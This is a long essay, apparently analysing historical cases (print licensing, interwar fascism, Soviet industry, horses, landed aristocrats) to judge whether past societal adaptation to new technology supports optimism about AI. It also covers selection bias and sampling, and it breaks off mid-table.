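In England the Crown gave the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, control of nearly all printing. In return, the guild policed printing for the government by searching for illegal presses, which also rid the guild of competitors. The Licensing Act of 1662 renewed the system and required an official's approval before publication. For much of the time the Act was in force, the government's own *London Gazette* was practically the only newspaper.

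The House of Commons let the Act lapse in 1695. *When the Law Advances Access to Learning* (2017) describes how the philosopher John Locke lobbied against the censorship and the monopoly. The Commons' stated objections were mostly practical, such as high prices and searches of private houses. Members then tried several times to replace the system but couldn't agree on a new one. English press freedom therefore began partly by accident, as Treisman argues many democracies did.

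The Stationers wanted their protection back, and when Parliament wouldn't restore licensing, they borrowed an argument from the writer Daniel Defoe and asked for a law to protect authors. The Statute of Anne, passed in 1710, gave the author of a new book, or whoever bought the rights, the exclusive right to print it for fourteen years, plus another fourteen if the author was still alive. Authors had never had this right in law, and once it expired, anyone could print the book cheaply. London booksellers went on claiming permanent rights until they lost in the House of Lords in 1774.

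The government found other ways to limit the press. In 1719 it hanged a young printer, John Matthews, for a pamphlet that supported a rival claimant to the throne. A stamp duty, introduced in 1712 and abolished in 1855, made newspapers too expensive for most workers for much of that time.

Toleration was just as partial. The Edict of Nantes ended the French wars in 1598 by letting Protestants worship in certain places, but Louis XIV revoked it in 1685. The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, added Calvinism to the Empire's legal faiths and made it harder for a prince to convert his subjects by force. England's Toleration Act of 1689 let most Protestant dissenters worship freely but excluded Catholics. Each of these settlements followed long conflicts in which neither side had eliminated the other.

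### What can an optimist claim?

The economic benefits came fairly soon in some places. Dittmar found that the populations of cities with early presses grew about 60% faster than those of similar cities between 1500 and 1600, though they had grown no faster before then. The gains were concentrated in ports, where merchants could use printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping. But population growth does not show that pay rose, and economists have found no sign that printing raised income per person in whole countries. Dittmar and Seabold report that the pay of Italian professors rose sharply after printing arrived, while the gap between skilled and unskilled workers' pay across Europe hardly changed.

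In Germany, the wars seem to have cancelled the advantage of having an early press. German cities with early presses grew more slowly between 1500 and 1800 than those without, and Dittmar links this to the Thirty Years' War, which emptied flourishing cities. According to Rubin, Magdeburg was among the first cities where a printer published Luther's theses. The emperor's army sacked it in May 1631, and about 20,000 people died.

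Anyone who credits the printing press with modern science and free elections should also hold it partly responsible for deaths like those at Magdeburg. An optimist can fairly reply that kings and generals caused these deaths, not printers, but the press's link to science and elections is at least as indirect. It is also easier to decide that the benefits outweighed the harm in the twenty-first century, when none of the people harmed are still alive.

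England took over two centuries after printing came into wide use to establish lasting rules for it. The Dutch did so sooner. By the early seventeenth century, their republic had Europe's liveliest book trade and left religious minorities largely alone, although the law gave them few rights. The long delay elsewhere was therefore not inevitable, which is probably the most encouraging part of this history for an optimist about AI. But the Dutch had first rebelled against a king who burned Protestants, and they remained at war with Spain, apart from a twelve-year truce, until 1648.

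## Why did some industrial societies turn to fascism or state socialism?

Industrialisation, like printing, led to fairly peaceful reform in some countries and to catastrophe in others. According to *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix 2023), 28 countries had competitive elections and votes for all men after the First World War. They made up 42% of independent states, up from about a fifth in 1914. By 1940 only 13 were left.

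Germany had invaded some of the missing countries, such as Norway and the Netherlands. But in Italy, Austria, Poland and Germany itself, democracy had collapsed from within. Germany is the hardest case for an optimist. By 1919 its workers had the vote, legal unions, an eight-hour day and the world's oldest national social insurance. By 1934 they had lost free elections and their unions.

Boix argues that twentieth-century technology should have made democracy easier. Early factories mostly needed unskilled workers, but assembly lines and electric machinery needed people who could read instructions and repair equipment. These workers earned more, so incomes became more equal and owners had less to fear from voters. Germany had plenty of such industry and still turned to fascism, so favourable technology was not enough. Boix accepts this and writes that the outcome also depends on how politicians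 respond.

### Landlords, late starters and weak conservatives

The sociologist Barrington Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966) offered an influential explanation of why Britain, France and the United States became rich and free while Germany, Japan and Russia became dictatorships. Times Higher Education's *The Canon* (2009) still described it as the richest account of how economic forces and class interests led to these outcomes.

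Moore traces the difference to relations between landlords and peasants. English landlords turned to commercial farming early and cleared peasants off the land, so they didn't need the state to force anyone to work for them. Landlords in eastern Germany and Japan kept using political power to repress the people who farmed their land. Their alliance with a strong state and with industrialists too weak to govern alone prepared the way for fascism. In Russia and China, peasant revolts helped bring Communists to power.

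Under Moore's theory, large landowners should have been important to fascism, but many Nazi voters lived far from any great estate. In July 1932 the party won 51% of the vote in Schleswig-Holstein, a region of mostly family farms. Moore's defenders can reply that landowners had more influence over political leaders than over voters. President Paul von Hindenburg, who appointed Hitler chancellor, owned an estate in East Prussia and listened to neighbouring landowners.

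In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) argued that countries which industrialise late follow a different path from Britain's. British mill owners paid for growth largely from their own profits. German industry relied on big banks, and Russia, which had few banks, relied on the state. In *Financing Late Industrialisation*, Suesse and Grigoriadis (2025) support his account of Russia. They found that factories with better access to the Russian State Bank grew faster and became more mechanised, especially where commercial banks were scarce.

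The evidence is much weaker for the political conclusion that late industrialisation gives a country poor prospects for democracy by leaving it with a powerful state and a middle class that depends on that state. Sweden also industrialised late, and it became one of the world's most stable democracies.

The political scientist Daniel Ziblatt thinks democracy survived where conservatives had parties strong enough to win elections. In Harvard Gazette's *The rocky road to democracy* (2017), he describes the papers of Lord Salisbury, a rich landowner who feared in the 1860s that working-class voters would ruin him. By the 1880s Salisbury led the Conservative Party and worked with organisers who studied population data to find him a majority. He still disliked democracy in principle but had learned to win elections. German conservatives tried to build a similar party in the 1890s and failed, which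 left the right controlled by interest groups and vulnerable to radicals.

In Ziblatt's account, Britain's rich could accept losing an election because they expected to win a later one. But strong parties may partly result from security rather than cause it. France also fits the account poorly, because its conservatives were badly divided yet its democracy lasted until the German invasion of 1940.

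### When does a coup pay?

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extended the vote because they could not make a believable promise to give the poor money. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2000) uses the same idea to explain how democracies fall. Poor voters tax the rich, so the rich may want to take power back. A coup disrupts the economy, but the rich lose less from this in a slump, when their incomes are already lower.

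Suppose a rich family earns 100 in a normal year and 50 in a slump. A coup would destroy 60% of that year's income and end the taxes that pay for redistribution. The taxes saved in later years are worth only four times a normal year's bill, because democracy will probably return at some point. In a normal year, the family would lose more from a coup than it would save at any of the tax rates below. The table shows what each choice is worth to the family in a slump.

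| Tax rate | Pay the usual tax | Pay no tax this year | Support a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 50 | 40 |
| 7% | 46.5 | 50 | 48 |
| 10% | 45 | 50 | 60 |

At 5% the family tolerates democracy. At 7% voters can prevent a coup by suspending the tax until the slump is over. At 10% even suspending it wouldn't prevent one. Voters would do better to promise a permanently lower tax, but here the poor have the commitment problem. The rich wouldn't believe the promise, because voters could raise the tax again once the danger had passed.

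Voters choose higher taxes where incomes are more unequal, so the model predicts that unequal countries will move in and out of democracy. Argentina did so for half a century, with coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

The rich can also prevent democracy in the first place by paying for an army. In the model they do so if

M < T

where M is what the army costs each rich person per year and T is what democracy would cost them. In fairly equal countries, occasional handouts are enough to prevent a revolution. In very unequal ones, T is so high that repression is cheaper than reform. Democracy is most likely to begin at levels of inequality between these extremes. The model assumes that the army always obeys and always wins, and it implies that any technology which makes repression cheaper will make reform less likely.

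This theory fits Latin America better than interwar Europe. Mussolini and Hitler both led mass parties, and a head of state appointed each of them to office. A theory of their rise has to explain why so many people who were not rich supported them.

### Fear of socialism in Italy

Italy's government took the country into the First World War in 1915 against the wishes of most members of parliament. The Socialist Party had opposed the war, and in 1919 it doubled its vote share to 32.3%. By then its official aim was a violent revolution like Russia's. In 1920 workers occupied factories across Italy, and the number of towns under Socialist control rose from 300 to 2,100.

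Mussolini's Fascists had won no seats in 1919, but they now offered to fight the Socialists. An official in Pavia reported in 1921 that landowners were paying the Fascists for protection against peasant strikes. By October 1922 Fascists had carried out 2,120 recorded acts of political violence, including 709 killings.

*War, Socialism, and the Rise of Fascism* (Acemoglu, De Feo and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the rise of socialism helped cause the rise of fascism. Left-wing towns were less likely to support Fascists anyway, so a simple comparison of Socialist towns with others would have been misleading. The study instead compared 5,775 municipalities by how many of their foot soldiers died in the war. These deaths depended largely on chance and were unrelated to 16 prewar features of the towns, including literacy, strikes and earlier Socialist votes. Towns that lost more men voted more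 heavily for the Socialists in 1919 and then suffered more Fascist violence.

The estimates imply that the Socialists' gains between 1913 and 1919 account for most of the Fascist violence. Those gains also account for 1.3 percentage points of the Fascists' 5.1% average vote in 1921, though that estimate is imprecise. In 1924 they account for 8 points of the Fascists' 62%, but by then Mussolini was prime minister and his followers were intimidating voters.

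The researchers also considered whether angry veterans, rather than fear of socialism, explained the link. They found no sign that towns with more deaths were more nationalist in 1919, and deaths did not lead to more fascism where Socialists were weak. The effect was stronger where landowners were well organised. Most of the extra Fascist votes came from people who had supported other right and centre-right parties.

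Fear of revolution therefore helped to destroy democracy in Italy, although it had probably helped to extend the vote in Britain. One reason may be that Italian men already had the vote by 1919, so the rich could no longer offer it as a concession, and the Socialists were asking for their property.

In October 1922 about 25,000 Fascists marched on Rome. Prime Minister Luigi Facta wanted to use troops to stop them, but King Victor Emmanuel III refused, so Italian soldiers never had to choose whether to obey such an order. The king then asked Mussolini to form a government.

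### Spending cuts and singing clubs in Germany

The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, while the number of unemployed Germans rose from 1.4 million to 5.6 million. Unemployment alone is a poor explanation for the Nazis' rise, because it was also very high in the United States, which kept its democracy, and because jobless Germans were more likely to vote Communist than Nazi.

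*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) attributes part of the party's rise to the policies of Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from 1930 to 1932, who cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. Central government spending fell by 14% in real terms, and state spending by 8%. In data on 98 cities and 1,024 districts, an increase of one standard deviation in austerity was typically associated with an increase of a quarter to a half of a standard deviation in the Nazi vote.

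Cities might have cut spending for reasons that also made their voters angry, so the researchers looked at how much of each city's budget had come from the central government in 1929. Cities that relied more on this money lost more of it when Berlin made its cuts, whatever local politicians wanted, and the link between cuts and the Nazi vote remained. Cuts to health and welfare had the largest effect. In cities with data on deaths, the link between these cuts and the Nazi vote weakened once the researchers accounted for mortality, which suggests that suffering partly explains it.

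The evidence on taxes is weaker. Changes in the wage tax had almost no connection with the Nazi vote in the two elections of 1932. The study also explains differences in the Nazi vote between places better than it explains the party's national rise.

Ziblatt's theory fits what happened to the main conservative party, the German National People's Party. Its vote fell from 14.2% in 1928 to 7% in 1930, and the party split over whether to support Brüning. The larger faction, led by the newspaper owner Alfred Hugenberg, moved towards the Nazis.

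*Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) found that the Nazi Party recruited faster in German towns and cities with more clubs per head, although many people expect clubs and associations to help a country resist dictatorship by teaching members to trust and work with one another. The study counted clubs of all kinds, from singing societies to pigeon breeders, in 229 towns and cities and compared the numbers with records of who joined the party. People joined at a rate 27% higher in towns with an above-median number of clubs per head than in towns below the median. After adjustment for religion, occupation and town size, one standard deviation more clubs per head was associated with at least 15% faster recruitment.

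Nazi sympathies probably did not create the clubs, since towns whose associations had sent delegates to left-wing congresses in the revolution of 1848 still had more clubs in the 1920s. The clubs most likely gave existing Nazis a place to meet and persuade their neighbours. Their effect on votes was fairly small, about 1.4 percentage points in 1930.

How much clubs helped the Nazis also depended on local politics. Outside Prussia, they helped a great deal in states with unstable governments, but not at all in states with stable ones. In Prussia, Germany's largest state, the link was weak. A coalition led by Social Democrats governed there from 1919 to 1932, partly because parliament could remove a government only if it agreed on a new one at the same time. The Prussian police banned party uniforms and for long periods stopped Hitler from speaking in public.

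This is some of the best evidence that well-designed institutions could have contained the Nazis, but Prussia's institutions couldn't withstand the national government. Franz von Papen, who had replaced Brüning as chancellor, removed the Prussian government in July 1932.

### Soviet industry and its cost

State socialism mostly began outside industrial societies. About four fifths of Russia's people lived in the countryside when the Bolsheviks seized power in 1917, and most of the country's heavy industry was built later. Communist parties took over industrial countries such as East Germany and Czechoslovakia only after the Soviet army had defeated German forces there.

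Stalin's first five-year plan began in 1928. The government needed grain to feed growing towns and pay for foreign machinery, so from 1929 it forced peasants into collective farms and took much of what they grew. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. In 1930 the police recorded more than 13,000 protests and riots in the countryside.

Peasant resistance pushed Stalin to retreat that March, and within months the share of peasant households on collective farms fell from over half to about a quarter. But the government resumed collectivization later that year and kept seizing grain after poor harvests. In early 1933 it barred starving peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food. Most estimates put deaths from the famine at 5 to 9 million, including about 3.5 to 5 million in Ukraine and 1.5 million in Kazakhstan.

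Soviet steel output rose from 4.3 million tonnes in 1928 to 17.7 million in 1937. Economists disagree about what this did for living standards. Robert Allen estimates in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that consumption per person rose by a fifth or more over those years, while others have found that it hardly rose. Even if Allen is right, the average leaves out the people who had starved.

Soviet workers had unions, but the unions worked for the state. In 1929 Stalin's allies removed the unions' leader, Mikhail Tomsky, who wanted them to keep defending workers' interests. The unions' main task became raising output, and they held no national congress between 1932 and 1949. A 1940 decree made leaving a job without permission a crime punishable by two to four months in prison. Britain had abolished most such penalties in 1875.

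The Soviet state also provided free schools, health care and pensions. Life expectancy rose from about 44 years in the late 1920s to about 70 in the mid-1960s. The later Soviet record on living standards looks fairly good compared with that of tsarist Russia, but the record on formal rights and actual influence was dismal. Although the constitution of 1936 gave every adult the vote, ballots offered only one candidate for each seat.

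### How the dictatorships ended

| Dictatorship | End | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1943–1945 | Allied invasion |
| Germany | 1945 | Complete military defeat |
| Japan | 1945 | Defeat and American occupation |
| Portugal | 1974 | A coup by army officers tired of colonial wars |
| Spain | 1975–1978 | Franco's death, then reform from inside the regime |
| Poland and East Germany | 1989–1990 | Strikes and protests, after Soviet leaders gave up using force to protect their allies |
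| Soviet Union | 1991 | Failed reforms, economic crisis and nationalist movements |

German society did not correct itself under Hitler. Some officers tried to kill him in July 1944, but most soldiers fought until the country was in ruins. West Germans learned from the experience after the Allies defeated the regime, and their 1949 constitution adopted Prussia's rule that parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a new one.

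The Soviet Union is a better example of correction from inside, but that correction took 74 years. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, meant to save Soviet socialism by reforming it, so its collapse resembles the democratisations that Treisman attributes to rulers' mistakes.

### Did the regimes' need for people limit them?

Dictators in this period needed human workers, officials and soldiers. If such dependence protects people, as Kulveit and colleagues suspect, it should have restrained these regimes.

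A general strike helped defeat a coup in Germany in March 1920. Right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp the new chancellor, but millions of workers went on strike, many civil servants ignored his orders, and he gave up after four days. German unions did not call a general strike when Papen took over Prussia in 1932 or when Hitler became chancellor in 1933. One reason among several was that about six million people were looking for work, so employers could easily have replaced strikers.

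Public anger could still influence the Nazi government. In August 1941, after Bishop Clemens von Galen preached against the killing of disabled patients, Hitler halted the programme that was gassing them. It had already killed about 70,000 people, and doctors and nurses secretly went on killing patients with drugs and starvation.

The Soviet government also made concessions to people without political rights. When it raised food prices in 1962, workers in Novocherkassk went on strike, and troops shot 26 people dead. But the government avoided raising official meat prices again until 1991, even though the subsidies became very expensive.

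Rulers could also need people's work without giving them any influence. By 1944 Germany relied on more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of whom it had forced to work. Governments could use foreign troops against their own citizens as well. When Hungarians rebelled in 1956, many Hungarian soldiers refused to fight the rebels or joined them, so the Soviet Union sent its own army.

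The need for human killers did not prevent mass murder either. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his men to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, but said older men who didn't feel up to it could be excused. The historian Christopher Browning reports in *Ordinary Men* that about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted. More dropped out after the shooting began, but most carried on, and they killed about 1,500 people.

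Soldiers did refuse orders in August 1991, when Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, called for a general strike from the parliament building while crowds surrounded it. Commanders of elite units declined to storm the building, and the coup collapsed in three days. People who disobeyed the plotters had a rival government to obey instead, as in Berlin in 1920, but the policemen at Józefów and the peasants of 1930 had none.

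## Are the successes a fair sample of history?

An optimist who describes how Britain, Sweden and the United States industrialised, but leaves out the failures in Germany, Italy and Russia, makes adaptation look much more reliable than it was. People also make the mistake of treating successes as inevitable, and they may forget that some disasters would leave nobody to record them.

### Picking the winners

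Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how picking cases by their outcome has misled careful scholars. Many wanted to know why a few developing countries had grown so fast, so they studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. They noticed that all five governments kept tight control of workers, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

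Studies that concluded that repressing workers speeds growth had looked only at fast-growing countries, but slow-growing countries might have repressed workers just as much. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent legal strikes) to 4 (banned or government-run unions, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth per person from 1960 to 1982. In East Asia, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the differences in growth. Across the developing world they accounted for only 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. The scores are rough and Geddes didn't adjust for other causes, so her results don't disprove the theory, but the pattern that suggested it doesn't hold across the developing world.

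Geddes ran a similar check on Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, which drew mainly on France, Russia and China and held that foreign military threats set off revolutionary crises. She looked at Latin American countries with the kind of villages and landowners that the theory requires. She found seven crushing military defeats with no revolution in the next twenty years, and only one, Bolivia's, that led to a revolution.

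An optimist who studies only successful adaptations can make the same mistake. British and American workers had votes and legal unions, and ordinary people in both countries kept their political power through industrialisation. German workers also had votes and legal unions in 1919, but Germany was a dictatorship by the end of 1933.

A study's conclusion can also depend on when the study ends. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that Chile's inflation would fade as rival groups learned that none of them gained from it. His figures ended in 1961, after two years of inflation at 10% or less, but prices soon rose fast again and hyperinflation followed in the 1970s. A history of American unions that ended in 1955 would be misleading in the same way, because it would leave out their later decline.

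### Making success look destined

Someone could include every case and still misjudge how easily each might have turned out differently. The British historian Herbert Butterfield named this habit in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), where he criticised historians who sorted people of the past into friends and enemies of progress and wrote as though events had always been heading for the present. The Whigs were the British party that such historians tended to favour.

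Butterfield's main example was religious liberty. He called it "merely a mental trick" to draw a line from Martin Luther through generations of Whigs to modern freedom. Sixteenth-century Protestants and Catholics both persecuted people. Toleration came out of the conflict between them, and many on both sides would have hated it.

Several of the successes could have turned out differently. Britain extended the vote five times between 1832 and 1928, but Earl Grey presented the first extension as a way to end hopes of universal suffrage, and the Chartists' campaign failed. In the United States, the Supreme Court upheld the Wagner Act by five votes to four. If one more justice had voted against it, historians might now describe the strikes of the 1930s as another failure like the steel strike of 1919. Democracy in western Europe recovered after 1940 because the Allies won a war they could have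 lost.

Near misses like these should lower an optimist's confidence. If a reform had only an even chance of passing, its success is weak evidence that the next one will pass.

Butterfield's book also has weaknesses. A column from the American Historical Association (2012) points out that he didn't cite any of the Whig historians he attacked. He held that nobody can trace any one feature of the modern world to a single cause four centuries earlier. If he was right, pessimists can't draw long-range lessons from history either. But researchers have had some success tracing the effects of riots and radio signals over a few years, which is often enough to tell whether a reform almost didn't happen.

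### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Some failures would be missing from any sample, however carefully chosen. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) point out in *Anthropic Shadow* that people can never find in their own past an event that would have prevented them from existing, and argue that this makes us underestimate the risk of such events.

Suppose that over some long period a planet has an even chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption, and that its people survive such an eruption one time in ten. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and only 50 of them, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Anyone who took 9% as the risk would be too low by a factor of 5.5. In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors who find one in their past is

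PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If nobody could survive (Q = 0), the share is zero however large the risk is.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this reasoning overlooks that long survival is itself evidence of safety. For example, the risk of an eruption might be either 50% or 5% per period, depending on the kind of planet. People have a 0.25% chance of lasting ten periods on the dangerous kind and a 63% chance on the safer kind, so people still alive after ten periods have good reason to think they live on the safer kind. Thomas calculates that the two effects cancel out, which makes a long historical record a reliable guide. This result depends partly on how people should reason from the fact of their own existence, which philosophers still dispute.

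The outcome of this dispute matters little for the argument from past adaptation, because the anthropic shadow applies only to catastrophes that leave no observers. Ćirković and colleagues mostly discuss asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars. Among past technologies, nuclear weapons come closest to posing this kind of threat, but even a nuclear war would probably have left survivors who could record it.

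Dictatorship, slavery and famine leave survivors, graves and government records. Historians can count these failures, so an optimist who leaves them out can't blame a lack of evidence.

But a whole country can disappear from the data without everyone in it dying. Waldner and Smith warn in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that even a study of every existing country can mislead if the cause under study affects which countries survive. France used modern rifles to conquer the West African kingdom of Dahomey in the 1890s. A study of the states that were independent in 1914 would therefore include France but not Dahomey.

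### What three failures do to the odds

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for estimating the chance that something will succeed next time. After s successes in n trials, the estimate is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that before the first trial, every success rate p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After five successes in a row, each value of p is weighted in proportion to p⁵, which favors high values. The estimate is the weighted average of p, which is ∫p⁶dp ÷ ∫p⁵dp = (1/7) ÷ (1/6) = 6/7.

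Suppose an optimist counts five successful adaptations and no failures, and a critic then adds three failures that the optimist had overlooked.

| Cases counted | Successes | Failures | Estimated chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimist's list | 5 | 0 | 6/7, about 86% |
| With the overlooked failures | 5 | 3 | 6/10, or 60% |
| The optimist's list, with related cases merged | 2 | 0 | 3/4, or 75% |
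| The full list, with related cases merged | 2 | 1 | 3/5, or 60% |

These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has an agreed list of adaptations, and another author might find ten successes or a dozen failures.

The last two rows are there because Laplace's rule treats each case as an independent trial, like a coin toss, but historical cases influence one another. Lloyd George studied Germany's social insurance before he introduced Britain's. Mussolini's success encouraged Hitler. The Allied victory in 1945 restored democracy in several countries at once, so those countries are closer to one success than to five or ten. Merging related cases can raise or lower the estimate, but it always leaves less evidence to support it.

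A fairer sample starts with a list that someone could have made before knowing the outcome. Boix's list of the democracies that existed after the First World War comes close. Fewer than half of them were still democracies in 1940, but most of those that had ceased to be democracies by then are democracies today, so the result can depend as much on the date chosen as on the countries.

### Whose success?

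A technology can be a success for one group and a disaster for another, so whether it is recorded as a success depends on whom the historian counts. The cotton gin is a stark example. One person could clean the seeds from about a pound of short-fibre cotton a day by hand, and from about fifty pounds with the gin that Eli Whitney patented in 1794. Cleaning no longer limited how much of this cotton planters could sell, so they wanted more enslaved people to grow and pick it. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from just under 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Owners and traders moved about a million of them from the older slave states to the new cotton lands, often separating families.

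American slavery was already profitable on tobacco and rice plantations before the cotton gin, and the gin's effect also depended on demand from British mills. But the gin complemented field labour, so each enslaved worker became more valuable, and their owners took the gain. Being useful gave enslaved people very little power, because their owners could use violence to make them work. They became free only through a civil war that killed over 600,000 soldiers.

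Most of the cotton that Lancashire's mills spun in the 1850s came from these plantations. An optimist who counts the British cotton industry as a success, but not the plantations as a failure, is counting only the better part of a single industry.

India lost out to the same industry. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that its share of world manufacturing fell from about 25% in 1750 to about 2% in 1900. Much of that fall reflects the growth of factories elsewhere, and India's political troubles in the eighteenth century also hurt its weavers. But Indians could not vote for the Parliament that ruled them. In 1882 the British government of India overrode the interests of people there by abolishing the remaining duties on most imported cotton cloth, partly under pressure from Lancashire, where many mill workers could vote by then.

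Britain's handloom weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage in 1808 and again in the 1830s, and it refused both times. Their grandchildren may have lived better than they did, but any improvement came too late to help the weavers themselves.

### The aristocrats who owned everything

Britain's landed aristocrats attract less sympathy than other groups that lost out, but their case is more worrying for anyone who expects people to stay in charge because they will own the AI systems. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud says English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening. They mostly missed out on the new wealth anyway. He fears people could similarly end up as nominal owners of a machine economy they neither run nor understand.

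Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge for the same comparison. Millidge's essay, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, gives three main reasons why owning almost everything was not enough:

- The most profitable kind of capital changed from land to factories, mines and railways.
- Landowners could not simply buy a share of all future growth, because much of it came from new firms that often paid for their expansion out of their own profits.
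- Even people who control something everyone needs rarely know how much each buyer would pay, so some of the gains go to others.

Some landowners, however, did very well out of industry, especially those with coal under their fields or land in growing cities. Duvenaud believes that aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms, but the timing suggests that factories were not the direct cause. The Adam Smith Institute's *Expropriating the rich* describes research that attributes the fall in landed incomes to a steep drop in farm prices in the last quarter of the nineteenth century.

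Readers of Millidge's essay also objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. One reply was that people notice the royal families who survived and forget the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Another reader pointed out that nobles once made up several per cent of the population in countries such as Spain, and that few of their descendants now live on rent from land.

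British aristocrats lost power to other people, but most remained comfortable. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, which was a gain for ordinary voters. If the parallel with AI holds, it supports a forecast of relative disempowerment more than absolute disempowerment.

### The horses nobody needed

Working horses are the clearest case of a group that became unnecessary, and their record looked excellent until shortly before that happened. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains that railways took over long-distance haulage but created much new work for horses carrying people and goods to and from stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. An English horse dealer who applied Laplace's rule to ten decades of growth would have put the chance of an eleventh at 11/12, or about 92%.

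Then the internal combustion engine took over the short journeys and the ploughing as well. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, according to a passage reproduced in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. Every horse could have stayed in work at a low enough wage, but that wage would no longer have covered the cost of its feed.

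This is a problem for the common argument that displaced workers will always find something else to do. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* points out that someone could have said the same about horses a century ago. *Reshaping the Landscape* reports that American horses and mules ate the produce of about 93 million acres of cropland in 1915, land that farmers could use for something else once they bought tractors. Duvenaud worries that using land and energy to support people may one day look similarly wasteful.

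But horses never voted, organised or owned property, and people decided how many of them to breed. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (quoted in DeLong's 2015 *Must-Read*), argue that people can live on income from capital and can vote for policies that keep them from becoming economically irrelevant. They add that ownership of capital has always been very unequal.

These differences make the horse a poor guide to what will happen to people, but it is still a good warning against trusting a long run of success. The aristocrats did have votes, property and political organisation, which protected their comfort much better than their power.

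### What a biased sample can still show

Cases chosen because they ended well can still prove that adaptation is possible, since one real success is enough. Geddes herself says that such studies are ideal for working out the details of how something came about and for suggesting possible causes. But they can't establish how often those causes lead to success.

Pessimists select their cases too. Horses, handloom weavers and aristocrats appear in arguments about AI because things went badly for them. A fair sample of occupations would also include the many that machines changed without destroying. The pessimists' choice of end date also matters. The number of horses in the United States had fallen to about 3 million by 1960, but it later more than doubled as people bought them for riding and sport. Whether that counts as a recovery depends on whether we measure the number of horses or their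 usefulness.

The two sides disagree partly about which outcome they are trying to explain. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, notes that such debates sometimes stall because of misunderstandings about the outcome under study. An optimist explaining higher living standards and a pessimist explaining lost influence could use the same cases and still disagree.

The best remedy is to compare each success with a similar failure. For example, comparing the British factory laws of 1819 and 1833 suggests that a rule needs paid inspectors, although better machines may explain part of the later law's success. We can learn more about how to enforce a rule on AI companies from this comparison than from a long list of laws that worked.

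## What made adaptation succeed where it did?

Five technologies eventually came under lasting rules in Britain or the United States. The people who pressed for those rules had very different means of getting them.

| Technology | First wide use | First binding rule | Durable settlement | Who pressed for it | Their leverage | Later undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print, England | 1476 | 1557, printing monopoly | 1695–1710, end of licensing, then copyright | Booksellers, MPs, writers such as Locke | Very little outside Parliament | No, but a tax kept newspapers expensive until 1855 |
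| Factories, Britain | 1770 | 1802, apprentices' hours | 1833, paid inspectors | Mill workers and their allies in Parliament | Strikes and petitions, few votes | No |
| Railroads, US | 1830 | By 1874, state rate laws | 1906, federal power over rates | Farmers and merchants | Votes | Rate rules mostly ended in 1980, safety rules survive |
| Finance, US | 1867, stock ticker | 1911, Kansas law on share sales | 1933–1934 | Depositors, investors, small banks | Votes, and withdrawing deposits | Partly, from 1980 |
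| Radio, US | 1920 | 1912, compulsory licences, designed mainly for ships | 1927, power to refuse licences | Station owners, manufacturers, listeners | Stations could ruin each other's signals | Licensing survives, the fairness doctrine ended in 1987 |

The settlement lag is the number of years between a technology's first wide use and the rules that durably governed it. It depends heavily on which dates one picks.

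| Technology | Lag in years, using the dates above | Shortest reasonable lag | Longest reasonable lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print | 234 | 81 | 379 |
| Factories | 63 | 3 | 97 |
| Railroads | 76 | 37 | 80 |
| Finance | 67 | 14 | 67 |
| Radio | 7 | 5 | 29 |

The factory lag is only three years if measured from the arrival of steam power in 1830, but 97 years if the settlement has to cover most large factories. The shortest lag for railroads runs from 1850, when the country had about 9,000 miles of track, to the Interstate Commerce Act. The shortest lag for finance starts in 1920, shortly before share ownership spread widely.

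The history of print shows that calling a settlement "durable" involves judging its purpose as well as how long it lasted. The Stationers' monopoly of 1557 lasted 138 years, longer than the Interstate Commerce Commission. The only reason it doesn't count as the settlement here is that its purpose was to control what people read.

Societies were very slow to regulate print and very quick to regulate radio, but the ranges for the other three technologies overlap too much to show a trend. The claim that societies have become steadily quicker at regulating new technology therefore relies on two cases.

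### Seven conditions

Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, but there are perhaps a dozen well-documented historical cases. That is too few to separate the conditions' effects statistically, so these verdicts rest on judgement. They draw on the vote, the unions and the dictatorships as well as the five technologies.

| Condition | Verdict | Case that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
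| Leverage of workers, soldiers or taxpayers | Close to necessary for lasting influence | British women won the vote in 1918 without a serious threat of revolution |
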